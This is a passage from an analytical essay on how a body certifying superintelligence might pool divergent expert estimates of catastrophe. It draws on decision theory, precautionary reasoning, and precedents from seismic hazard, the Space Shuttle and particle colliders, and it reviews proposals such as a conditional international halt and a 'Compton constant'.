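Delay could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. The loss from waiting would then be everything superintelligence might have achieved, rather than c.

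An international agreement could give the body more time, since it would no longer have to decide before an unrestrained rival caught up. Without one, it might be able to wait only once. If each period in the two-period model lasts a year and q is 0.4, there is a 60% chance that the year ends with the same five estimates and no time to wait for better ones.

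## When should the most pessimistic credible estimate decide?

All the rules so far combine the panel's five answers into one probability. A certifying body could instead keep the answers separate and calculate the expected value of each possible decision under each one. It could then apply the worst-case rule, which is to choose the decision whose lowest expected value across the credible estimates is highest. On the worked panel, the one expert's estimate of 60% often determines the decision under this rule.

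### Keeping every estimate

A pooled probability hides disagreement. The worked panel's linear pool would still be 13.32% if all five experts had given that number. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill describe two groups of coin experts in *Climate Change Assessments*. In one, everybody gives heads a probability of one half. In the other, half the experts think heads is certain and half think it is impossible. The average is one half in both groups, but it seems reasonable to have more confidence in the first group's average.

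Philosophers call a set of probabilities kept in this way an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

Elkin and Pettigrew assess this approach against eight conditions for pooling rules. Simply listing the experts' probabilities satisfies all eight, but none of the linear or multiplicative rules does. For example, the list is the same whether the experts update before or after the body collects their answers. After the safety test that divided everyone's odds by ten, the list would run from 0.01% to 13.04%.

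But the body can't decide from a list alone. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier model, which are 200 for success, −1,000 for a catastrophe, and −10 for waiting, which gives a 40% chance of learning the truth. A body that waits and learns nothing still has to choose whether to certify, so there are two ways to wait.

| Plan | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 198.8 | 194.0 | 188.0 | 140.0 | −520.0 |
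| Wait, then build unless the system proves dangerous | 189.2 | 186.0 | 182.0 | 150.0 | −290.0 |
| Wait, then build only if the system proves safe | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 66.0 | 22.0 |
| Refuse now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three experts would build now. The fourth would wait and then build unless the system proved dangerous, and the fifth would wait and build only if it proved safe.

Under a unanimity rule, the body prefers one plan to another only if every expert does. This rules out immediate refusal, because all five experts would rather wait and build only if the system proves safe. But it doesn't determine which of the other three plans to choose, so the law would have to make one of them the default.

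### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule

The worst-case rule does choose. Its standard form comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). If C is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker keeps, the value of an option f is

V(f) = the minimum of EUₚ(f) over every p in C,

where EUₚ(f) is the expected value of f if p is the right probability. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest V. On the worked panel, the minimum is always in the 60% column, or zero for refusal. The body should therefore wait and build only if the system proves safe, because 22 is the best of the four minimums.

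The worst-case rule explains a pattern of choices that no single set of probabilities can. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. Many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests that they think blue is more likely. For someone who treats every possible mixture as credible, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 with red and zero with blue. It is 2/3 with "not red" and 1/3 with "not blue". The rule therefore recommends both popular choices. A rival explanation is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

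Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from six conditions on a person's preferences. Four of them are ordinary:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings don't go round in a circle.
- The rankings don't flip because of an arbitrarily small change in the odds.
- An option that turns out at least as well as another in every possible situation is at least as good overall.
- The person isn't indifferent between everything.

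The fifth, certainty-independence, is that if you prefer one bet to another, you should still prefer it when a coin toss decides whether you get the bet or a sure prize, such as £50. Standard decision theory requires this for any third option, not just a sure prize.

The sixth, uncertainty aversion, is that if you are indifferent between two options, you should never consider a mixture of them worse than either. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow both have an unknown chance of winning. If you toss a coin to decide between them, your chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer the toss to either bet.

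Anyone who meets the six conditions chooses as though they had a set of probabilities and applied the worst-case rule to it. But the theorem derives that set from the person's choices and doesn't require it to contain every expert's opinion. A body that ignored the fifth expert and applied the rule to the other four would still meet all six conditions. The conditions therefore can't establish that the fifth expert's 60% should count.

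The worst-case rule can also go wrong when decisions are made one at a time. Suppose one ticket wins £15 if the marble is blue and loses £10 if it isn't, while another wins £15 if the marble isn't blue and loses £10 if it is. Under the rule, you would refuse each ticket on its own, although taking both guarantees £5. The philosopher Adam Elga used sequences of choices to argue against imprecise probabilities in general. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's argument falls short. Either way, a body that uses the rule should assess related applications together.

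### When waiting is dangerous too

The worst-case rule favours caution on this panel only because all five experts think waiting is safe. Suppose the panel adds a sixth expert, who puts the system's own risk at 1% but thinks a rival will probably cause a catastrophe unless the body builds now. The next table gives the lowest expected value of each plan for two versions of the sixth expert's estimate.

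| Plan | First five experts | Sixth gives the rival a 50% chance of catastrophe | Sixth gives it 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −520 | −520 | −520 |
| Wait, then build unless the system proves dangerous | −290 | −414 | −533 |
| Wait, then build only if the system proves safe | 22 | −470 | −578 |
| Refuse now | 0 | −500 | −600 |

If the sixth expert says 50%, the body should wait and then build unless the system proves dangerous. If the sixth says 60%, the body should build at once, although the fifth expert still thinks building carries a 60% risk. The decision now depends on how the two pessimists' estimates compare, and the four moderate experts have no influence on it.

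Averaging the six experts' expected values would favour building now in both cases, so the linear pool is also sensitive to the newcomer, but it would take the moderate experts' answers into account. To use either method, the body needs every expert's estimate of the danger of refusing as well as the danger of approving. If it asks only about the system, waiting will look safe because nobody was asked how dangerous waiting is.

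### Between the worst case and the average

Bradley and his colleagues describe two less extreme rules. One is a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected values:

V(f) = α × worst + (1 − α) × best,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is. With the original five experts, the body should build now if α is below about 4%. Between 4% and 28% it should wait and build unless the system proves dangerous, and above 28% it should wait and build only if the system proves safe. Like the worst-case rule, this one ignores everybody in the middle. If the fourth expert's estimate rose from 5% to 50%, nothing would change.

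The other rule takes a weighted average of the worst expected value and the mean across all the experts, so the middle estimates count. On this panel it never makes building now the best choice, because waiting has a higher mean expected value. With a weight above about 7% on the worst case, the body should build only if the system proves safe.

A body could also adjust the probability. Suppose it gives the highest estimate a weight of 10% and the geometric pool a weight of 90%. Then

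0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 2.05% = 7.8%.

This is well above the 2.5% at which waiting becomes worthwhile with these payoffs. A weight of 0.8% on the highest estimate is enough to exceed that threshold, because the pooled probability is already close to it. With a 10% weight on the 60% estimate, the adjusted probability also can't fall below 6%.

The calculation makes sense if the body really believes there is a 10% chance that the pessimist has understood something the others missed, but not if it chose 10% only as a safety margin.

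### More confidence for higher stakes

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker should need in a probability judgement before relying on it. Confidence here means how sure you are of your probability, not how likely you think the event is. For example, you can be very confident that a well-tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

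In Hill's model, the decision-maker has several sets of probabilities, each inside the next. The smallest contains only the most trusted estimates, and the largest contains every estimate worth considering. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares them to circles of scientists, with the leaders at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, then the whole scientific community. The community can accept the claim that a risk is below 5% with limited confidence if only the leaders agree on it, and with high confidence if everybody does.

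The stakes determine which set to use, and the decision-maker can then apply the worst-case rule to it. The table shows three sets the certifying body might use, with the lowest expected value of each plan.

| Estimates used | Build now | Wait, build unless dangerous | Wait, build only if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool only | **175.4** | 173.6 | 68.4 |
| 0.5%, 1% and 5% | 140.0 | **150.0** | 66.0 |
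| All five | −520.0 | −290.0 | **22.0** |

The best plan (in bold) changes with each set, although the payoffs stay the same. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, instead combines the nested sets with the unanimity rule, so preferences are undetermined when the decision-maker isn't confident enough for the stakes.

Hill mainly objects that the plain worst-case rule requires as much caution for a $1 bet as for a $1 billion one. His version instead lets people use their best guess when little is at stake. It also lets experts say how confident they are and leaves politicians to decide how much confidence a decision needs.

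For a certificate, however, the improvement may be small. Few decisions have higher stakes than whether to release a superintelligence, so the body will probably have to use its largest set, which gives the same result as the plain worst-case rule. Hill's version would help more with lower-stakes decisions, such as whether to allow a week of tests on an isolated machine.

The body would also have to measure confidence. Bradley and his colleagues model their approach on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which grades its confidence from "very low" to "very high" by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The evidence about superintelligence would rate poorly on both. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticises a related proposal by the same researchers, arguing that the IPCC couldn't apply it coherently and that it might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson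 and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend the proposal as making confidence judgements more consistent and more useful for decisions.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has its own way of reasoning from bad outcomes, the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) identifies three elements in most versions of the principle: a possible harm, enough evidence to take it seriously, and a remedy.

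The philosopher Daniel Steel adds two constraints. The remedy must be proportionate, meaning it shouldn't do more harm than the threat it addresses and should have as few side effects as possible. Uncertainty also shouldn't stop decision-makers from acting against a serious threat. On the worked panel's payoffs, proportionality favours waiting over immediate refusal, since waiting prevents the same harm and keeps a chance of the benefits. The sixth expert could use proportionality to argue against both waiting and refusal.

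Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, based on John Rawls's conditions for judging options by their worst outcomes. It applies only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, consider only realistic outcomes, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcome of the other options. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change…*, report that such principles have been gaining supporters.

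A certificate for superintelligence fits some of these conditions better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the probabilities are unreliable would help satisfy the first, though they use it to oppose restrictions. Extinction is clearly unacceptable. But many people care a great deal about the gains that would be lost by refusing a certificate, particularly if those gains include cures for diseases that are killing people now. And if a rival might build the system anyway, refusing doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome.

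*There is no core to precaution (2009)* argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture our intuitions about precaution as well as he claims. A handful of practices from navigation capture them better, it argues, and nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. A more common objection is that the precautionary principle is only a muddled version of cost–benefit analysis, which already justifies avoiding a small risk if the harm is bad enough. Hopster accepts this where the probabilities are well established, but argues that otherwise cost–benefit analysis either gives no clear answer or depends on guesses that look more precise than they are.

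*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is that we can't assign a precise probability, so we act as if the probabilities are unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know their probability. These reasons can lead to different decisions when the experts agree. If all five experts put the probability of catastrophe at 2.05%, a body that accepted only the first reason would have no more pessimistic estimate to use and would build, given the example's payoffs, while a body that accepted the second might still refuse.

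### How unreliable estimates should count

Sensible versions of the precautionary principle ignore harms that are too far-fetched. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G networks damage health. The harm would be serious, but he sees no credible scientific basis for the fear, so it doesn't justify precautions. Once a threat passes this minimum test, a worse harm needs less evidence to justify precautions.

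Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, raise a puzzle about the test. An expert may assign a harm a high probability using reasoning that may be unreliable. Multiplying that probability by the chance that the reasoning is sound makes harms predicted by weak reasoning easier to ignore. Yet it seems that people should be more careful when they don't know how large a risk is.

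Hopster replies that multiplying is correct if the outcome is fixed and already the worst realistic one. Carter and Peterson's intuition applies when uncertainty means the harm could be greater. Human extinction can't get worse, so on Hopster's view the body should multiply. If the fifth expert's reasoning has a 10% chance of being sound, the result is 10% × 60%, or 6%.

This leaves out the risk that remains if the fifth expert is wrong. If the geometric pool is right in that case, the total risk is the 7.8% calculated earlier. Low estimates need the same correction. If there is a 90% chance that the first expert's reasoning is sound, and the risk is 60% if it isn't, the total is about 6.1%, not the expert's 0.1%. The body should therefore lower its estimate of the risk when it doubts a pessimist's reasoning and raise it when it doubts an optimist's.

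### The highest estimate rises with the size of the panel

The worst-case rule has a statistical weakness even if every expert is honest. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and each expert's log-odds contain an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of experts would then answer between 0.2% and 4.3%. The table gives the typical highest and second-highest answers, averaged on the log-odds scale.

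| Panel size | Highest estimate | Second-highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 4% |
| 50 | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | 30% | 20% |

With 500 experts, the typical highest answer is 49%. The system is no more dangerous than before, but a larger panel is more likely to include somebody with a large upward error.

With the usual payoffs, the body should build when the risk is 1%. Under the worst-case rule, it would mistakenly wait 79% of the time with five experts and almost always with 50. With the geometric pool, it would make this mistake about 8% of the time with five experts and hardly ever with 50, because averaging cancels random errors. In the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, the highest answers were 100%, so no system could pass a worst-case rule that counted every answer as credible.

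If the assumed errors are right, the worked panel's 60% is unlikely to be just a large error of this kind, because only about one in 470 five-expert panels would include an answer that high. But the five answers are more spread out than those errors would suggest, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 in log-odds. If errors were that large and the true risk were 2.05%, more than a quarter of panels would include an estimate of 60% or more. The body can't tell from the number alone whether the fifth expert has made an ordinary error or seen a real danger.

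One remedy is to use a fixed percentile instead of the maximum. The 90th percentile of these noisy answers is about 6.5%, and on a large panel it stays there as more experts join. On a panel of five, though, each expert is a fifth of the total, so the 90th percentile is close to the maximum.

### A veto and a reason to exaggerate

Under the worst-case rule, any member whose estimate counts as credible can block a certificate, whether by mistake or on purpose. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who knows the group will keep every probability could submit an extreme, unsupported one, making the group's range so wide that it is almost meaningless.

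An expert might exaggerate the risk for a respectable reason. Suppose every expert believes the risk is 1%, but one of them thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the body assumes. That expert thinks the body should wait, but an honest answer of 1% will lead it to build. By answering 60%, the expert can get the decision they think is right, but the body would then mistake one person's values for evidence about the risk. Less respectably, an expert who works for one AI company could exaggerate the risk to block a competitor's certificate.

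Exaggeration also affects the linear pool. On a panel of five, one expert who moves from 1% to 60% raises the pooled estimate by nearly 12 points. But the effect shrinks as the panel grows, and the other experts' answers still count. Under the worst-case rule, the effect is just as large on a bigger panel, and nobody can cancel it by giving a lower number. Other experts can counter it only by exaggerating the danger of waiting. The sixth expert, for example, could reverse the decision by putting that danger at 60% instead of 50%.

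### Which estimates are credible?

The body can limit errors and exaggeration by testing estimates before it applies the rule. A range set only by the experts' own opinions already excludes invented disasters that no expert believes in. Elkin and Wheeler argue in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* that when peers disagree, the resolution should stay within the range of their views. This sensibly restrains officials, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the right answer can be higher than every estimate, as it was for the two machine inspectors.

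A test of stated reasons would require each expert to explain how they reached their number. The body could ask for a sequence of steps like Carlsmith's and check that they produce the stated probability and don't contradict known evidence. A lone expert who knows about a failed safety test could pass, while an exaggerator would have to invent an argument that others could attack. But good reasons for worrying may not justify saying 60% instead of 10%, and officials might reject an argument because it is unfamiliar. The test should also apply to the 0.1% estimate, since an unexplained low estimate can mislead the body just as badly.

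A track-record test would exclude experts who have forecast badly on other questions. It relies less on officials' opinions about the arguments and could catch people who are careless with numbers. But the 2022 tournament gave no good reason to discount either high or low estimates of long-run risk, and a poor record on other questions is a weak reason to ignore a specific warning about a safeguard.

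The body could instead count an estimate as credible only if at least two experts gave an estimate that high or higher. The highest credible estimate from the panel in the worked example would then be 5%, and the worst-case rule would recommend waiting, then building unless the system proved dangerous. Like trimming only the top of the panel, this requirement removes a lone high estimate whether the expert is exaggerating or has found a danger the others missed. Two exaggerators could still get a high estimate counted by agreeing on a number.

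The requirement should be a share of the panel rather than a fixed number of experts, because the second-highest estimate also rises with panel size. In the earlier table, it rises from 2% with five experts to 14% with 50. Adherents who all rely on the same source should count as one.

A combined test would avoid some of these faults. An estimate could count if its author explained it and at least one colleague who disagreed with the number accepted that the argument might be right. An expert who was alone in spotting a danger would then have to persuade only one such colleague that it was possible, not that it was likely. Someone exaggerating the danger would find that harder, though not impossible.

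Every test of this kind has a sharp boundary. Suppose the body counts the fifth expert's 60% estimate only if it thinks the argument behind it has at least a 5% chance of being right. That expert then controls the decision at 5.1% but has no influence at 4.9%. Some critics similarly object that the precautionary principle depends too much on which threats count as realistic and too little on how probable they are. Hopster replies that the boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on either side. But a disputed outlier on a panel of qualified experts is unlikely to be a clear case. If the body can say roughly how likely the fifth expert's argument is to be right, it can use that probability as the weight on the 60%. Small changes in its opinion of the argument will then change the estimated risk only slightly.

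## How have safety authorities handled outliers, and what is proposed for AI?

Regulators have dealt with disputed high estimates of other dangers. The case closest to the worked panel is earthquake risk to American nuclear power stations. One expert's model raised the average, and government agencies argued for years about whether to leave him out.

### Expert 5

A seismic hazard study estimates the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level in any year. Plotting this probability for each level gives a curve that falls as the shaking gets stronger. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that geologists disagree about where they start, how big they can get and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. Their different opinions produce different curves, which the analyst has to combine.

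Two large studies did this in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites for a group of utilities. The two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most sites. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) report in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that nobody ever fully explained why.

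Part of the explanation was a member of Livermore's ground-motion panel identified in the documents only as Expert 5. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* (1992), Livermore had recognised by 1987 that his model could dominate the highest curves, particularly at sites on rock. Critics doubted his method of building a model of eastern earthquakes from western measurements, and questioned whether the model fitted the eastern recordings as well as his colleagues' models did.

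EPRI had no comparable outlier, but one was unlikely because its analysts chose three ground-motion models themselves after holding a workshop. The Department warned that this method might have understated the uncertainty, so EPRI's range could have been too narrow even if Livermore's was too wide.

Livermore later questioned its experts again, and Sobel (1994) reports the updated estimates. Expert 5 had changed his model by then. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) reports that the mean hazard fell significantly in preliminary results for the Savannah River Site, a government nuclear complex in South Carolina. But other experts had also narrowed their ranges for how often earthquakes occur, and the ground-motion panel had treated random variation more carefully, so the fall doesn't measure Expert 5's influence alone.

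### Mean or median hazard

The dispute about Expert 5 was also about which average to use. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (Cornell, 1991) compared the two studies at about 70 sites. Their medians were consistent, but their means and 85th percentiles were far apart. A few very high curves can cause this, as the 60% estimate does on the worked panel.

The median's stability is an advantage in a regulation, since the required strength of a building shouldn't depend on which laboratory did the study. But two medians can agree just because neither responds to the extreme curves, and those curves might be right. The mean takes them into account, so it is the better guide to how often to expect dangerous shaking.

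The U.S. Department of Energy accepted that a safety criterion stated as a single yearly probability calls for a mean, but it didn't trust the mean from either study. It recommended taking the median from each study, leaving Expert 5 out of Livermore's, and applying a correction factor to get a "pseudo-mean". The factor was 1.80 for probabilities associated with low and moderate hazard and 1.65 for those associated with high hazard. The Department also decided not to rely on anything below the 15th percentile or above the 85th in either study.

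An earlier draft had included Expert 5. One reviewer, in *Part A Comments*, objected that this raised the peak acceleration, a measure of how hard the ground shakes, by about 25–40%. The draft's stated reason for using the higher, more cautious figures was that a final answer about the two studies was 1.5 to 2 years away, and engineers' conclusions would then be less likely to change. But if an assessment called for major upgrades to an existing building, the engineers were to repeat it without Expert 5.

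The reviewer pointed out that small extra margins can enter at many steps of a seismic evaluation. A certifying body faces the same problem if it adds some caution when eliciting probabilities, pooling them and making the decision. The draft justified keeping Expert 5 by citing the margin he added, which has nothing to do with how likely he was to be right. This justification also gave engineers grounds to reconsider his estimate just when acting on it became expensive.

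The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 199* describes guidance from the early 1990s that limited the median yearly probability of shaking stronger than a nuclear station's safe-shutdown level to 1 in 100,000. The Commission derived this limit from the hazard at 29 existing sites, so using means instead would have raised both the calculated hazard at those sites and the limit. The choice between median and mean therefore mattered less than it seems, except where an outlier affected some sites more than others, as Expert 5 did with rock sites. A body certifying superintelligence can't set its threshold this way, because there are no existing superintelligences whose risk society has already accepted.

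### Advice from the seismic committee

The Department, the Commission and EPRI then set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wrote the 1997 recommendations. The sponsors asked for guidelines on carrying out hazard studies, and some also wanted the committee to resolve the differences between Livermore's results and EPRI's. The committee decided that advice on future studies would be more useful. It concluded that differences between hazard studies came more from procedure than from earth science.

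Budnitz and colleagues reserve the word "outlier" for an expert whose interpretation is far from the others' and who can't support it with solid data or reasoning. They warn that if all experts are weighted equally, one indefensibly high probability can dominate the combined figure. Even the outlier might not consider that figure representative of the profession.

The committee gives the example of an expert who assigned a probability of 100% to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this expert a fifth of the influence. But the expert might admit to being the only one in a hundred specialists who took such earthquakes seriously. The committee wants a panel to represent the whole profession, so it suggests a weight of 1/100 instead.

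If the fifth expert on the panel in the worked example had their weight cut to 1/100 and the other four shared the rest equally, the linear pool would be 2.23% and the geometric pool 0.75%. With a threshold of 2%, the certifying body would still refuse the certificate under the linear pool, but not under the geometric pool.

The share of a profession that holds a view is also weak evidence of whether the view is correct. The committee aims to give policymakers a fair picture of what scientists think, much as Dietrich and List defend the linear pool as a fair way to represent a group, but a certifying body wants to know whether the system is safe. Under the committee's definition, a pessimist who can show the results of a failed safety test isn't an outlier and shouldn't lose influence as one. But the study's leader and the other panel members judge the evidence, and they may be the ones who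 overlooked the danger.

The committee sees little reason to reduce the weight of an unusually low estimate, because it barely affects the arithmetic mean. This would be bad advice for a body that used the geometric pool, where the 0.1% estimate in the worked example has more influence than any other.

Most of the committee's advice is about the discussion experts have before their estimates are pooled. In the most complex studies, one person or a small team takes responsibility for the result. The experts study the same data and question one another's models, and they should be able to explain a colleague's reasoning even if they reject it. Each expert then gives a personal estimate and a separate estimate of what the whole profession would conclude given the same information. At the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would choose if they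 could use only one, but their answers were very similar when they divided weights among several models.

The committee aims for consensus about what the profession thinks, which is easier to reach than consensus about the earthquake risk itself. A law that adopts the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of broad scientific consensus would therefore have to require agreement that the risk is low. Otherwise, all five members of the panel in the worked example could agree that informed opinion runs from 0.1% to 60%, a consensus that would not support a certificate.

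The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission still accepts this approach to hazard studies, and its updated guidelines add a more rigorous framework for deciding when to revise an old study. A certificate for superintelligence would need a similar framework if the developer kept changing the system after approval.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. The linear pool of the two extremes is 0.5%, and the geometric pool is 0.03%. Over the whole program, NASA lost two Shuttles, including Challenger, in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

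| Estimate of the risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Linear pool, 0.5% | 0.68 | 15% |
| Geometric pool, 0.03% | 0.04 | 0.09% |
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.00009% |

The record fits the engineers' figure best. It is hard to reconcile with the geometric pool, which weights the engineers' and managers' estimates equally on a logarithmic scale, where the managers' estimate is extreme.

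Neither pool made the best use of the information, however, because the two sides had very different reasons for their estimates. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that success was almost certain or that it should be almost certain.

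Anyone who had asked both sides to explain their figures could have seen which had the better evidence. Asking experts to explain their figures would also help a certifying body, but it has no record of earlier superintelligences to settle the disagreement.

### Particle colliders

In 1999 people began to ask whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth. One fear was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

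The physicists who reviewed the danger calculated upper limits on the probability of disaster from physical evidence, rather than polling their colleagues and averaging the answers. They argued that similar collisions happen in nature, since cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group put the limit at 2 in 100 million, while the most conservative limit from Brookhaven's reviewers was about 1 in 100,000.

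The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the reviewers and other commentators had called such limits reassuring without asking how small the risk needed to be. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a probability of 2 in 100 million meant an expected 120 deaths, and 1 in 100,000 meant 60,000. Kent argued that, to be consistent with how governments limit radiation hazards, the yearly risk of destroying the world should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵, even without counting future generations.

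By that standard, the certifying body would refuse the system in the worked example without pooling the panel's estimates, because even the most optimistic one, 0.1%, means an expected 8 million deaths at today's population if the catastrophe is extinction.

One reply to Kent is that the astronomical evidence set only an upper limit on the risk. The reviewers also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower. Perhaps, too, no safety argument is reliable enough to meet his standard. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then at least 1 in a billion, however low the argument's own estimate is.

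An authority can answer a frightening argument without deciding how much weight to give the person making it, as the collider reviews did. This works when there is strong evidence against the argument. Superintelligence has no natural precedent that could provide such evidence, so the certifying body would have to rely on tests of weaker or confined systems. The colliders have operated safely since the reviews, but that is only weak evidence that the reviews' method was sound, because safe operation was almost certain whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10¹⁵.

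### Counting false alarms

People remember the Shuttle engineers' estimates because NASA lost the Shuttles. If 20 experts had given similar warnings about 20 other machines and only one had been right, the Shuttle case would look the same. To decide how seriously to take a lone warning, the certifying body needs to know how often such warnings, including forgotten ones, prove correct.

The best-known count of false alarms is in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013). Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms leading to unnecessary regulation, and concluded that only four were, including the 1976 US mass vaccination campaign against swine flu. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still debating it.

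Hansen and Tickner's list is useful evidence against the claim that regulators constantly react to imaginary dangers, but it doesn't show that 84 of every 88 warnings are right. They started from accusations of false alarm, so the list leaves out warnings that nobody acted on and nobody criticised. Some of the undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

A better count would start with every dissenting estimate that safety panels recorded over some period, then follow each one for a fixed time. It would also need to record the probabilities, because an expert who gives a 5% chance of disaster isn't proved wrong if no disaster happens. If 20 experts each gave an accurate 5% estimate for a different case, about one of those cases should end in disaster.

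Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. Expert 5 changed his model, which suggests his original estimates were too high. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later found that newer data and models indicated a larger earthquake hazard at some eastern power stations than earlier estimates had. This doesn't vindicate his method, since the increase could have other causes. Still, an analyst who declared him wrong in 1992 might have concluded too quickly that the lower estimates were right.

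### Conditions and confidence in AI proposals

The most detailed plan for a conditional halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor and approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The halt might last for decades.

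They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open:

- Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over several years.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project carries out the development with due caution.

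The first condition is the easiest to check, because researchers can define problems in advance and see whether anyone solves them. It tests a field's performance, much as Cooke's test questions test an expert's, and it has the same limitation, since success on weaker systems may not carry over to a superintelligence. The consensus condition does not specify who has to agree or how strongly.

Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A limit hundreds of times below 10% would be under 0.1%, so every member of the worked panel would refuse the certificate. Scher and colleagues don't adopt such a limit, though. They expect that world leaders might one day have to compare the risk of building superintelligence with the risk that a secret project builds it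 first. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern their proposed agreement. They don't explain in the main text how the council should treat dissenting scientists.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped develop the atomic bomb. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton was prepared to abandon the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million.

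Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create political support for international safety rules. The proposal would require companies to state their confidence as a number, which others could challenge. It includes no method for combining different numbers and no limit that the result must fall below. In Buck's account, Compton had such a limit before the probability was calculated. The companies would also be estimating the danger of their own products, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence of safety than agreement among independent experts.

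Other researchers start from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined how to express confidence in such an argument, using as an example the claim that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so could improve the argument.

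They suggest using language models as the panel in a Delphi exercise to estimate confidence in the smallest claims. This makes the process easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the models independent. Such a panel might add little, since 241 models gave similar answers about extinction. Their method also helps developers decide which "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might fail, to investigate first. This allows a pessimist's objection to be included in the argument without anyone having to decide how much weight to give the pessimist.

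| Approach | Pooling rule | Threshold | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
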